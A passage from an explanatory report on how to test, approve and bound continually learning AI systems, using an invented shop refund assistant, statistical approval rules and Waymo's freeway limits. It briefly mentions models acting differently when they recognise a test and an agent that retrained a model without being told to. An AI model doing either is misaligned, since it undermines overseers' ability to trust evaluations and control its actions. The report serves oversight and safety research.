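There is much less reason to expect this pattern in a learned model. Kuhn and colleagues note that the training data, in effect, program a neural network. A failure need not come from a single faulty instruction triggered by two values, because the model's answer can depend a little on everything in the message. The answer may also vary from one attempt to the next. If the assistant mishandles a certain pair of values one time in ten, a single test of that pair will miss the problem nine times in ten. It takes 29 tests of the pair without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

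How testers divide a feature into values also affects which errors they catch. Suppose they split the time since purchase into "up to 60 days" and "more than 60 days", and use day 200 to test the longer period. The drifted assistant, which wrongly grants refunds from day 61 to day 70, would pass the test, and the coverage report would still show 100%.

Coverage can still help testers find weak spots in learned models. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used it to select harder test sets from a collection of handwritten digit images. This is a good reason to search the uncovered combinations first. It does not establish that models seldom fail on combinations of three or more features, so a full pairwise score is weaker evidence of reliability for a learned model than for a router.

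### Histories as part of the test

When a system keeps learning, a test scenario has to include what the system has already experienced, and there is little research on this. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on testing AI agents and related systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether test results stay valid over time, compared with 105 on how well the systems behave. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that testers have few established methods to borrow.

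The number of possible histories grows faster than the number of requests. The order of training matters, as it did when Llama was trained on three harmless tasks, and ten batches of corrections can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Testers could run one order and then its reverse, so that each batch comes before every other batch in one run and after it in the other, but there is no reason to assume that a model's behaviour depends only on which of any two batches came first.

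Replaying last year's requests to a shop's new assistant also leaves out how customers and staff would react to its answers. If the assistant starts granting refunds on day 66, customers may tell their friends, and more late requests will arrive. Those refunds in turn change what staff see and correct.

### Trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing such histories in a sandbox, a closed environment where a system can learn without affecting anyone. They use the word "trajectory" for the path a system's behaviour takes. They aim to map which kinds of behaviour a system can develop, and how likely each is under typical use or under attack. They also want to forecast where a system already in use is heading, which is a task for monitoring.

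The sandbox runs many long series of sessions in parallel. Testers can write the inputs in advance to compare conditions or stage an attack. They can also use simulated users who respond to what the system does. If an agent chooses its own next step, the sandbox must let it explore. The system receives feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own review of its work, and learns from it through the same mechanisms as the real product. At regular intervals, the testers pause the learning, so that the system doesn't learn from the test questions, and measure its capabilities and tendencies.

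For the refund assistant, one run might cover a simulated month. Simulated customers send requests, including some about late parcels, and simulated clerks with access to courier records decide the difficult ones. The assistant trains every simulated night. Every fifth night, testers pause the training and test the current version on the same 2,995 out-of-rule cases. They can then repeat the simulation with more late parcels, stricter clerks or a group of fraudsters. In the invented example, the rise in wrongly granted refunds would show up well before the end of the second month.

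Some earlier experiments were already small scenario tests, including the customer-service simulation that ended in a sudden collapse. The interval between measurements matters, because testing less often than every ten rounds would have made the cause of that collapse harder to find. The behaviour of the simulated people matters at least as much. If the simulated clerks never make an exception out of kindness, the test can't show whether the assistant would learn the wrong lesson from one. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a sandbox that looks artificial may give reassuring results only because the model knew it was being tested.

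### Two obstacles

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two ways sandbox results could mislead even with realistic users. Both come from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

One limit on scenario testing is extreme sensitivity to small differences, or chaos. If the gap between two nearly identical copies of an assistant doubled every night, a 0.1% difference would exceed 10% within a week. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four nights. Weather forecasters face this limit even though they know the governing equations well, because small errors in their measurements keep growing. If a learning system is chaotic, a sandbox run that begins almost exactly like the real deployment may end quite differently. Adding randomness does not remove the problem, since random systems can amplify small differences too.

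The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A history that starts near one of them moves towards it, and testers who watch that history learn nothing about the others. The refund assistant could plausibly have two. In most months staff might approve only a few late requests, and the nightly data would keep the assistant passing such requests to them. During a courier strike they might approve nearly all of them, and the assistant would learn to grant late requests by itself. Staff would then stop seeing these requests, so the assistant would go on granting them after the strike ended. Testers could simulate a thousand months without a strike, see every one end well, and miss this second state.

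Testers need little evidence to prove that either problem exists. Two nearly identical runs that diverge exponentially are enough to show chaos, and one run that settles into a new state is enough to show another end state. Proving that neither problem exists would require a guarantee about every condition the system could reach, including those that no run came near. When every run ends well, the system may be sound, or the testers may have missed a rare sequence of inputs that leads to a bad outcome. An attacker has a reason to look for that sequence, and the harm may last long after the attack.

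A sandbox test with no failures is still useful evidence, because the zero-failure formula works for whole histories as well as for single requests. If 300 simulated months all end well, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such months end badly. This holds even for a chaotic system, provided the simulated months are a fair sample of real ones. But lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 months, which at 30 nights each means 89,850 rounds of training.

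A limit of 1% also doesn't rule out rare disasters. If one history in 10,000 leads to a bad end state, 300 runs have only about a 3% chance of including such a history. A shop with one central model might accept a risk of one in 10,000, but if it kept a separate learning model for each of its 40,000 customers, it should expect about four of those models to reach a bad end state.

Nobody yet knows how common either obstacle is in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both plausible for every form of continual learning, from long conversations to weight changes, and recommend looking for them in today's products. They also suggest that developers choose ways of learning that are easier to test, such as update rules that make small differences shrink over time. However, making a system more stable may also make it harder for it to leave a bad end state.

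### Objections to trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for a general-purpose learning system to avoid both chaos and multiple end states, but they argue that only experiments can settle the question. This justifies doing the research, but it gives a developer who has to decide on a release this year nothing to rely on.

Others think extensive testing before release is already futile, because users can build new kinds of agent around any language model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testers need better ways to predict what such agents will do. They see trajectory evaluation as part of developing these methods, since agents learn within a session and may also keep memories.

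Filters on a system's output can stop plainly harmful text, but they may not be sufficient, because the system may develop abilities or habits that they miss or catch too late. For example, the message telling a customer about a wrongly granted refund looks exactly like a correct one, so a filter would need the purchase date to tell them apart.

Some developers would say they already do all this, since they fine-tune models in various ways before release and hire people to attack them. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar but object that current tests don't use information about where and how a particular system will be deployed. That criticism is fair, but developers could close the gap by extending their existing tests.

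The strongest alternative to scenario testing is the older practice of running the full test after every learning step, which is used for systems that learn a sequence of well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that a general-purpose system with a separate version for each user would need too many tests, but this objection does not apply to the refund assistant. Running 2,995 tests every morning is a better use of the shop's money than an elaborate sandbox, although a few simulated months before release could still reveal that kind-hearted clerks are teaching the assistant to ignore the 60-day rule.

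## Statistical rules for approving one update after another

If the shop runs 2,995 tests every morning, it also needs an approval rule, a fixed procedure for deciding whether the night's update may replace the current version. Using the new version if it passes every test, and otherwise keeping yesterday's, is a sound rule for any single night, but it can fail over a year.

### How small risks add up

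A version whose failure rate is only just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test set at 95% confidence. If every proposed update is bad in this way, and the shop tests each one independently, the chance that at least one of G updates gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^G.

If a test approves 5% of bad updates, its errors are independent, and every update is bad, the chance of approving at least one bad update is 51% after 14 updates and 92% after 50. If only one update in ten is bad, the chance is still 22% after 50 updates and 84% after a year of nightly updates.

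Worse versions pass less often. A version that fails 0.2% of the time, twice the shop's limit, has a 0.25% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. If the shop produced such a version every night, it would have a 60% chance of approving at least one within a year. A version ten times over the limit would almost never pass. Separate nightly tests therefore protect the shop well against sudden, large failures, but much less well against versions slightly over the limit.

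### Bio-creep

Many approval rules deliberately allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one on some measure, because improving one measure often slightly worsens another. Over many updates, these small losses can add up to a large one. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where researchers may only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last.

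Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. They measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update is acceptable on its own, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower.

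One rule, "Reset", compared each proposal with the most recently approved model. Over 200 steps it approved about nine updates on average, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Comparing every proposal with the original model prevented this, and both measures ended at about 78%. But that rule only prevents performance from falling below the original model's. In another simulation, the first model scored 70%, and later proposals improved for a while before alternately worsening and improving. Almost every proposal beat the first model, so the rule approved updates that lost much of the gain, and the software ended at 75%, compared with 80% under stricter rules.

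The two stricter rules require each new model to be acceptable in comparison with every model approved before it. One also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 steps. The other allows more bad approvals as the developer delivers more proven improvements. Both kept the deteriorating software at about 78%, but they also slowed down good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement of 4 points, average performance over the period was about 75%, compared with 79% for a rule that approved everything.

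These results assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that a generally worse model was sometimes the better one, the first of the stricter rules approved models that ended at 63%, while software that never changed ended at 77%. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), lets the software decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. If conditions change only gradually, this keeps the average loss within a set margin of that penalty, though losses can still be high in some weeks. The refund assistant can similarly decline by passing a request to staff.

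The shop could run into bio-creep quickly. If it let each version be 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the previous night's, the permitted loss over a year would be 36.5 points. A fixed comparison version avoids this, but the shop will eventually want to replace it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) treats each replacement as an update that has to pass its own test. The total permitted loss is then the margin against the current comparison version plus the margins allowed at each replacement. With a margin of 1 point throughout and four replacements in a year, the assistant could lose at most 5 points, provided the shop keeps the same measure and mix of requests.

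### Reusing the same test cases

The shop could save money by writing 2,995 test cases once and reusing them every night, but the test would gradually lose its value even if no case ever entered the training data. If staff adjust the training whenever a version fails and try again until one passes, they are selecting versions that happen to do well on those particular cases, whether or not the versions are better in general.

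In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) measured how far this can go. They simulated a developer whose first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each had passed. It altered the model's weights on irrelevant variables, one at a time, and kept going in any direction that was approved.

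When each change was checked with an ordinary test at a 10% error level, the developer got at least one worse model approved in 75% of runs. The tests also showed the final model's AUC rising by at least 0.02, when its true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This developer was trying to overfit, which few real developers do, but saw only whether each change passed or failed.

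The remedy is to reveal only whether an update passed and to divide the permitted error among all the tests the developer could reach. Each pass or fail can lead to a different next version, so 15 updates make 32,767 possible tests. Dividing the error equally leaves so little for each test that many good updates are rejected. The improved procedures transfer an approved update's share of the error to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation of 15 mostly beneficial updates, the best of these procedures approved 5.5 on average, compared with two under equal division, and the final model's AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75.

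This helps a hospital that has 800 carefully labelled cases and updates its software a dozen times. For a year of nightly updates, however, the number of possible tests has 110 digits. An organization that can generate new cases cheaply is better off doing so.

### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents continual validation, a method that combines fresh test data with an error budget that lasts for the system's whole life. The method was designed for AI analysts, agents that examine a dataset and reach a decision, such as whether a new product feature increases sales. It aims to control false positives, in which the analyst reports an effect that does not exist. A validator measures the false positive rate by simulating datasets without the effect and counting how often the analyst reports one.

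For each proposed update, the validator goes through the following steps:

1. It freezes the new version, including the model, prompts, tools, memory and decision thresholds.
2. If the version uses a new kind of information, the validator adds scenarios in which that information varies.
3. It simulates new datasets for every scenario and runs the frozen version on them.
4. From the number of false positives, it calculates an upper limit on the version's error rate in each scenario.
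5. It puts the version into service only if every one of these limits is low enough. Otherwise the current version stays.

What changes from one update to the next is how confident the validator must be. Let δ be the lifetime risk, the highest acceptable probability of ever approving a bad version. For update number r, the upper limit may be wrong with a probability of at most

δ_r = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²).

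Here δ₀ is a small reserve for possible mistakes about the error rate of a standard statistical analysis, which the validator also runs for comparison. The second update gets a quarter of the first one's share and the tenth gets a hundredth. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ − δ₀, however many updates follow. Rejected updates use up their share too.

The main theorem states that

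P(a bad version ever passes) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … = δ,

where a bad version is one whose true error rate exceeds the permitted level in at least one of its test scenarios. The proof is short. A bad version can pass only if the upper limit calculated for it is too low, which happens at update r with a probability of at most δ_r. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. It does not matter how the developer chose the update, or even whether the developer was trying to cheat, because the test data did not exist when the validator froze the version.

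Sun and colleagues wanted each decision to have at most a 5% chance of being a false positive, and they set the lifetime risk at 0.5%. They required each version's error rate to be below 4.52% rather than 5%, to allow for the small chance that a bad version is in service.

### Two tests of the method

The researchers tried the method on two analysts. One judged bioequivalence studies, which test whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body the same way a reference product does. The other used the results of user experiments to decide whether to launch a feature in a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update meant to help the analyst detect more real effects. The researchers ran every approval rule 20 times and then measured the true error rates with separate simulations.

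| Approval rule | Bioequivalence: runs that ever exceeded 5% error | App features: runs that ever exceeded 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 60% |
| Approve if the analyst detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Test on a fixed benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Choose among options tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without any check, error rates reached 0.098 for bioequivalence and 0.183 for app features, compared with at most 0.045 and 0.044 under continual validation. Requiring an improvement did not prevent high error rates, and in the app example it allowed a version with an error rate of 0.817. An analyst that reports effects more readily finds more real effects but also more false ones, so a rule that rewards only detection favours analysts that report effects too readily.

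Making the analysts safe reduced their power, the share of real effects they detect. Continual validation kept 82% of the power that an ideal rule, approving only valid improvements, would have achieved for bioequivalence, and 96% for app features. Choosing among options tested in advance was equally safe but kept only 52% and 80%, because it could not approve decision rules that the model invented along the way.

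In one run, the model proposed checking the app data every day and launching as soon as the result looked good, which raised the error rate to 0.17. The validator rejected this. The model then proposed launching early only on very strong evidence and adjusting the threshold for the final day, and its final version had an error rate of 0.043. In this example, the fixed benchmark did as well as continual validation, with 98% of the ideal power, because it happened to include the scenarios in which the bad updates failed. The fixed benchmark in the bioequivalence example did not include such scenarios.

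For both analysts, a language model planned the work but ordinary code did the calculations. The researchers could therefore test the decision rules with little computation, because they didn't have to run the language model each time. The tests covered only ten rounds, which is few for a method meant to be used throughout a system's lifetime, so the guarantee for later rounds depends on the proof.

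### A lifetime budget for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop applies this budget to wrongly granted refunds. It accepts a lifetime risk of 0.005, needs no reserve because it uses no comparison analysis, and keeps its limit of 0.1% for requests outside the rule. If the shop allows no failures in the test, it must test update r on n such requests, where n is the smallest number for which 0.999^n ≤ δ_r.

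| Update | Permitted chance of wrongly passing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 329 | 5,794 |
| 7th | 1 in 16,120 | 9,683 |
| 30th | 1 in 296,000 | 12,593 |
| 365th | 1 in 43.8 million | 17,588 |

The permitted chance of approving a bad version shrinks more than 100,000-fold over the year, but the number of tests only triples, because each additional clean test multiplies a bad version's chance of passing by at most 0.999. After ten years of nightly updates, the shop would need about 22,200 tests a night. The first year takes about 5.7 million tests, roughly five times as many as the simple rule of 2,995 a night. Under this stricter rule, the chance of ever approving a version above the limit stays below 0.5%, even if every proposed version is bad.

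A shop that planned to stop after 365 updates could divide the budget equally and run 11,193 tests each night, about 4.1 million in all, but it would have no budget left for another update.

Requiring a perfect score also blocks good versions. An assistant that wrongly grants one refund in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only a 56% chance of passing the first night's test and a 17% chance of passing the 365th. The shop can fix this by using a larger test that allows a few failures. It has to set the test size and the number of allowed failures in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would make the calculated limit invalid.

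### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the scenarios the validator simulates. The drifted refund assistant could pass all 17,588 tests if none of them involved a request that was only a few days late. Sun and colleagues checked their approved bioequivalence analysts on 690 scenarios the validator had not used. The error rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of them and peaked at 5.8%. This is reassuring, though the new scenarios were variations on the same kind of study. It helps to draw some scenarios at random after freezing each version, which in a further experiment led the validator to reject twelve updates that raised the error rate at study sizes missing from the original set.

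The guarantee also applies only to frozen versions. An agent that stores a note after each case becomes a new version each time, so its memory has to stay fixed between approved updates. The refund assistant meets this condition because it learns only at night. If it also learned from each conversation during the day, the guarantee would stop applying after the first one. The theory also assumes that a version cannot tell simulated cases from real ones, which may not hold for models that recognise tests.

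An approval rule also needs accurate test scores. If the shop wanted to test the politeness of 17,588 messages, it would probably use another language model as the judge. Lonkar simulated an approval rule with a similar shrinking budget and an automatic grader that overrated new versions by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. Raising the number of tests from 5,000 to 80,000 per update made no difference, because more tests only give a more precise estimate of the grader's inflated scores.

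In a simulation that used invented scores and no real agent, comparing the grader with a trusted method on a separate sample for each update eliminated all harmful approvals. The rule approved only 66% of the beneficial updates with 5,000 tests and 5,000 comparisons, but approved all of them with 20,000 of each.

Finally, limiting one kind of error doesn't ensure that a system stays useful. Continual validation doesn't count handing a case to a human as an error, so an assistant that passed every request to staff would be approved every night. Lonkar's rule therefore also requires a meaningful improvement on at least one chosen goal and sets a maximum loss for each ability the developer wants to protect.

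### Which evidence an update makes out of date

A shop needs more than one test result to judge whether its refund assistant is safe. It may also have evidence that the payment software works, that staff can handle the cases they receive, and that the assistant refuses to reveal other customers' orders. Repeating every check each night would be wasteful, but the shop can't safely keep old results without asking what they depend on.

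Engineers who work on robots and vehicles have begun to trace these dependencies. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that predict the results of their actions before acting. If developers change the part that predicts what happens next, they can no longer rely on safety margins derived from its old errors. If they change how the system scores possible outcomes, they can no longer rely on earlier tests of its choices. A new sensor can invalidate results about reaction time even if the model stays the same.

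A change to one part of a system does not always require a full retest. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. If developers can show that an updated part keeps the same guarantees under the same assumptions, they may need to recheck only that part. If the update changes what the parts pass to one another, several safety claims may fail together. Evidence can also become outdated without an update, for example when the inputs drift away from those engineers used to set an alarm threshold. The paper proposes keeping a "continuous assurance case", a record that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions and is updated as the system changes.

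A nightly change to the refund assistant's weights makes all earlier tests of the model's answers out of date, even those on subjects other than refunds, because the same weights produce every answer. The change does not affect tests of a separate payment program that blocks any refund above $200. A new date format in the order database could invalidate every result that depends on the 60-day rule, even if the model stays the same.

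Testing each part of a system separately may also miss errors that arise when the parts are combined. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two bioequivalence tests each have an error rate of about 5%. An analyst that turns to the second test whenever the first finds no equivalence has an error rate of 5.87%, because it gets two chances to find equivalence wrongly. If the analyst can reach its decision only by a fixed set of routes, the validator can avoid this problem by testing a rule that reports an effect whenever any route does. The result then holds for any language model that chooses among those routes, so developers can replace the model without running new simulations.

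### Releasing an update in steps

Simulated customers may differ from real ones, so developers usually expose an approved version to real use gradually. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a 2026 paper on the software development life cycle, describes the usual steps. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live requests, but users see only the current version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version, and the developer compares quality, speed and cost. The developer then releases the new version to everyone if the results are good, or rolls back to the earlier version if they are bad.

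Silent running suits the refund assistant. The shop gets roughly three requests a day that are up to ten days late. A drifted version would record "grant" for these while the current version still passed them to staff, so the shop could notice the difference within a day or two without paying anything. A canary release to 5% of customers would include such a request only about once every six days. However, silent running can't show how customers would react to the new answers, because nobody sees them.

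These steps take time, and nightly learning leaves little time between updates. Lonkar argues that a version must not change during its canary release, since the developer would otherwise be watching a different system from the one that passed the tests. If the shop ran each version silently for a day and then gave it to a few customers for six days, it would have to release updates weekly or keep several versions on trial at once. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the canary comparison can also be unreliable if customers' requests are changing, and that the same change may have corrupted the new version's training. During a courier strike, for example, a version that has learned to grant late refunds may look like an improvement because staff are approving nearly all of them.

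The steps need adapting for a robot. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) notes that two versions can share a website's visitors but cannot both control one robot's motors, so the silent version has to run in a simulator.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that improves its own prompts in a weekly cycle. A new prompt goes live only after it passes regression checks (tests for things that used to work) and a staged rollout. The agent keeps no hidden memory between sessions, and anything it retains is stored in numbered files that the company can test and restore. In a two-week experiment with real users, the share of questions resolved without human help was 9.0 percentage points higher than with the old system. The new system also searched for information differently, so learning may account for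 only part of the gain, and the experiment measured usefulness more than safety.

Rollback works only if the developer restores everything the old version depended on. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* treats the whole configuration, including data transformations and search indexes, as the unit to restore. For the refund assistant, that includes the training set. If the shop restores last week's weights but leaves the clerks' exceptions in the data, the assistant will start learning from them again that night. The shop must also decide beforehand which results will trigger a rollback and who may order one, because delay can lead to more wrongly granted refunds, and a rollback does not recover that money.

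## How to write limits on use and on learning

An approval rule can enforce a limit only if the limit is written precisely enough to test. The shop's rule of $200 and 60 days is that precise, but many limits on AI systems are not. Developers of self-driving cars have had to write limits for conditions far more varied than those at a refund desk.

### Operational design domains

The use boundary of a self-driving car is its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions its developers designed it to drive in. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. According to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, BSI, these conditions can involve weather, place, time of day, traffic and the road.

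Developers need to do more than list the conditions for use. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls for developers to show that a self-driving car drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state. The car can hand control to a human driver or enter a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over. If developers can't show that the car is safe under the listed conditions, they may have to narrow the list.

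The international standard ISO 34503 gives developers a common format for the list. It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy and includes both fixed and changing ones, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). A pre-publication summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* lists the monitoring of those conditions as outside the standard's scope, so a developer could follow the format exactly and still build a car that can't detect when it has left its domain.

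Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the company's domain for California regulators. Within a mapped part of the state, its cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at any legal speed and at any hour. They may drive in rain and fog, but may not operate driverless when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". A car that meets conditions outside its limits should be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo may also tighten the limits at any time for some or all of its cars.

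Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. Satellite positioning shows whether a car is inside the mapped area, but a person or a system must judge whether snow is widespread. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes an "OD detector", a component that recognises when a car is outside its domain so that the car can refuse to drive. If the detector is a learned model, it will make mistakes too. Engineers train it on examples of all the ways they expect a car to leave the domain, then decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss almost no departures. The error rate they measure holds only if their examples resemble the departures that later occur, so the National Academies suggest having independent teams collect the test data.

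A car can also fail without leaving its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the model's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. When a system keeps learning, each update changes what the model can handle, but the written domain stays the same.

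### Waymo's freeway limit, widened and narrowed

Waymo opened freeways to its driverless service in stages. In January 2025 it let employees take driverless rides on Los Angeles freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo's autonomous robotaxis are starting to merge onto LA freeways* (2025). In March California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a domain that included freeways. In November Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, starting with early-access users, according to Jacobs's *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*.

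*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, paused it in May, and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars for a software change. Freeway service resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

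The changes did not solve the problem. Between October 1 and late November, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on November 9, three days after Waymo narrowed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures. Nobody was hurt in those three. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other US markets too. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

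The written domain allowed freeways and did not mention construction zones, so a car could meet every listed condition and still drive into one. A map made in advance does not show cones that a crew put out an hour ago. A car can avoid a closure only if it, or someone directing it, has information about the closure, so narrowing the limits probably helped less than Waymo hoped.

Narrowing a limit is still often the fastest remedy. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix, and every affected car had the interim update by April 20, according to NHTSA (2026). But in May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

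California also sets a minimum amount of evidence for wider use. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirement for an ordinary car is 100,000 test miles before commercial driverless service. Seven kinds of later change, including a change in the days of operation, require a modified permit, with more test miles and safety evidence. The 100,000-mile minimum is modest compared with the 1.6 million miles without a crash that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires to show that a car has no more reported crashes than human drivers.

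### Why "customer service only" is hard to check

Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish usage policies that forbid fraud, weapons development and other harmful uses. An ODD lists the conditions in which a system may operate and excludes the rest, whereas a usage policy mostly lists what is forbidden and allows the rest. Users can therefore use a general-purpose model in permitted ways that nobody has tested. A business that builds a product on the model can add a narrower limit, such as "customer service only".

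A limit such as "customer service only" is much harder to check than "below 40 mph". A car can measure its speed many times a second, everyone agrees on what the number means, and testers can try 39 and 41. Suppose one customer asks a refund assistant whether to see a doctor after getting an electric shock from a kettle, and another asks for help wording a complaint to the courier. Two clerks could reasonably disagree about whether either request is customer service. A program that sorts messages by topic would have to make the same judgement, usually with another learned model, and someone who wants free help with an essay can disguise the request as a question about a product.

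The shop can replace part of the vague limit with conditions that a program can check. It can open the assistant only to logged-in customers, require every conversation to concern one of that customer's orders, and limit the assistant's actions to granting a refund, asking a question and passing the case to staff. The assistant then can't book a courier or change an address, whatever the conversation is about. It might still give bad medical advice, so somebody has to read a sample of its replies.

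### Policy, training and external code

A developer can state a limit in a policy, train it into the model or enforce it with code outside the model. People enforce a policy, for example when a developer closes the account of a customer who breaks the rules. Learning can make the system more likely to help a customer violate the policy, so that more breaches succeed before anyone notices.

Learning can directly erode a limit that exists only in the model's training. Llama, for example, became less safe after training on three harmless tasks. An instruction in the model's prompt is only slightly more durable. Its wording stays the same, but learning changes the weights that affect how reliably the model follows it.

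If a separate payment program blocks refunds above $200, nightly training of the assistant cannot weaken that limit. Likewise, an assistant with no access to other customers' orders can't look them up, however its behaviour changes. A daily spending cap limits losses even from mistakes nobody foresaw.

This protection depends on how the shop builds the program. If the program takes the purchase date from the assistant's message rather than from the order database, it will repeat the assistant's errors. If it checks each payment separately, the assistant could refund a $600 order in three parts. Only people should be able to change the program, because some of the agents that Shao and colleagues tested built their own tools, and Irregular's agent retrained a model without being told to.

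The shop could have put its 60-day rule into the payment program too. The drifted assistant would still have tried to grant refunds on day 66, but the program would have sent those cases to staff. Clerks would have refused about 30 of them a month, and the mistakes would have stayed visible. But no simple program can decide whether a customer's account of a broken kettle is believable, so that judgement still depends on what the model has learned.

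### Limits on learning

The most direct way to limit learning is to restrict the training data. Kongsilp tested this by letting a shopping agent learn only from reactions that clearly showed success. For the refund assistant, the shop needs to change what it records as the right answer. A clerk who grants a refund on day 66 makes the right decision, but the assistant should still have passed the case on. If the nightly data give "pass to staff" as the answer for every request outside the rule, the assistant no longer learns to break the rule from refunds that clerks grant out of kindness.

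A developer can also limit the kinds of changes a system makes. SafeEvolve, which reduced harm in tests, allows deletions from risky skills but not additions to them. Some products already limit the pace of change. LinkedIn's customer-support agent revises its prompts weekly, but the company's experiment gives little evidence that this pace made the agent safer.

#### Small changes in weights

A cap on how far the weights may move is attractive because a program can measure the movement exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays almost the same. Liu and colleagues' method for compressed models includes such a cap, because each weight has to stay within its rounding gap.

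Suppose the assistant has a billion weights and compares "grant" with "pass to staff" by a score equal to the logarithm of the odds of granting. Suppose also that moving any one weight slightly changes the score by a thousandth of the movement. If an update moves every weight by one millionth, each in the direction that favours granting, the score rises by

10⁹ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 1.

A request that the assistant would have granted with 40% probability is now granted with 64% probability. An assistant that always gives its more likely answer would go from granting none of these requests to granting all of them. Training moves the weights in directions that make the desired answer more likely, so the small effects of these movements add up. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 0.00003.

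Large movements in the weights can also be harmless. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. A cap on movement would block this update but allow the dangerous one.

Stored memory has a similar problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's general abilities from single facts it holds, such as a memorised API key (a password that lets one program use another), and from its tools and permissions. Adding a one-line note with such a key barely changes a memory, but it could matter a great deal if the agent has a tool that accepts the key.

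Capping the change in behaviour makes more sense. The shop should measure this as the share of test cases on which a new version's answer differs from the released version's, so that small changes can't add up over successive updates as they do in bio-creep. It should also set a separate cap for each class of request. If requests up to ten days late make up 0.5% of the test cases, the assistant could change its answer to every one of them and stay within an overall cap of 1%.

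The distillation that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested is a softer version of this idea, because it discourages changes in the model's outputs without forbidding them. It kept Llama about as safe as the original model, but only over three tasks. Barez's article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes formal "drift bounds" that would automatically trigger a new evaluation if a system moved too far from its tested state. Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, and describes none of these ideas as fully developed.

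#### Fixed parts, pauses and suspension

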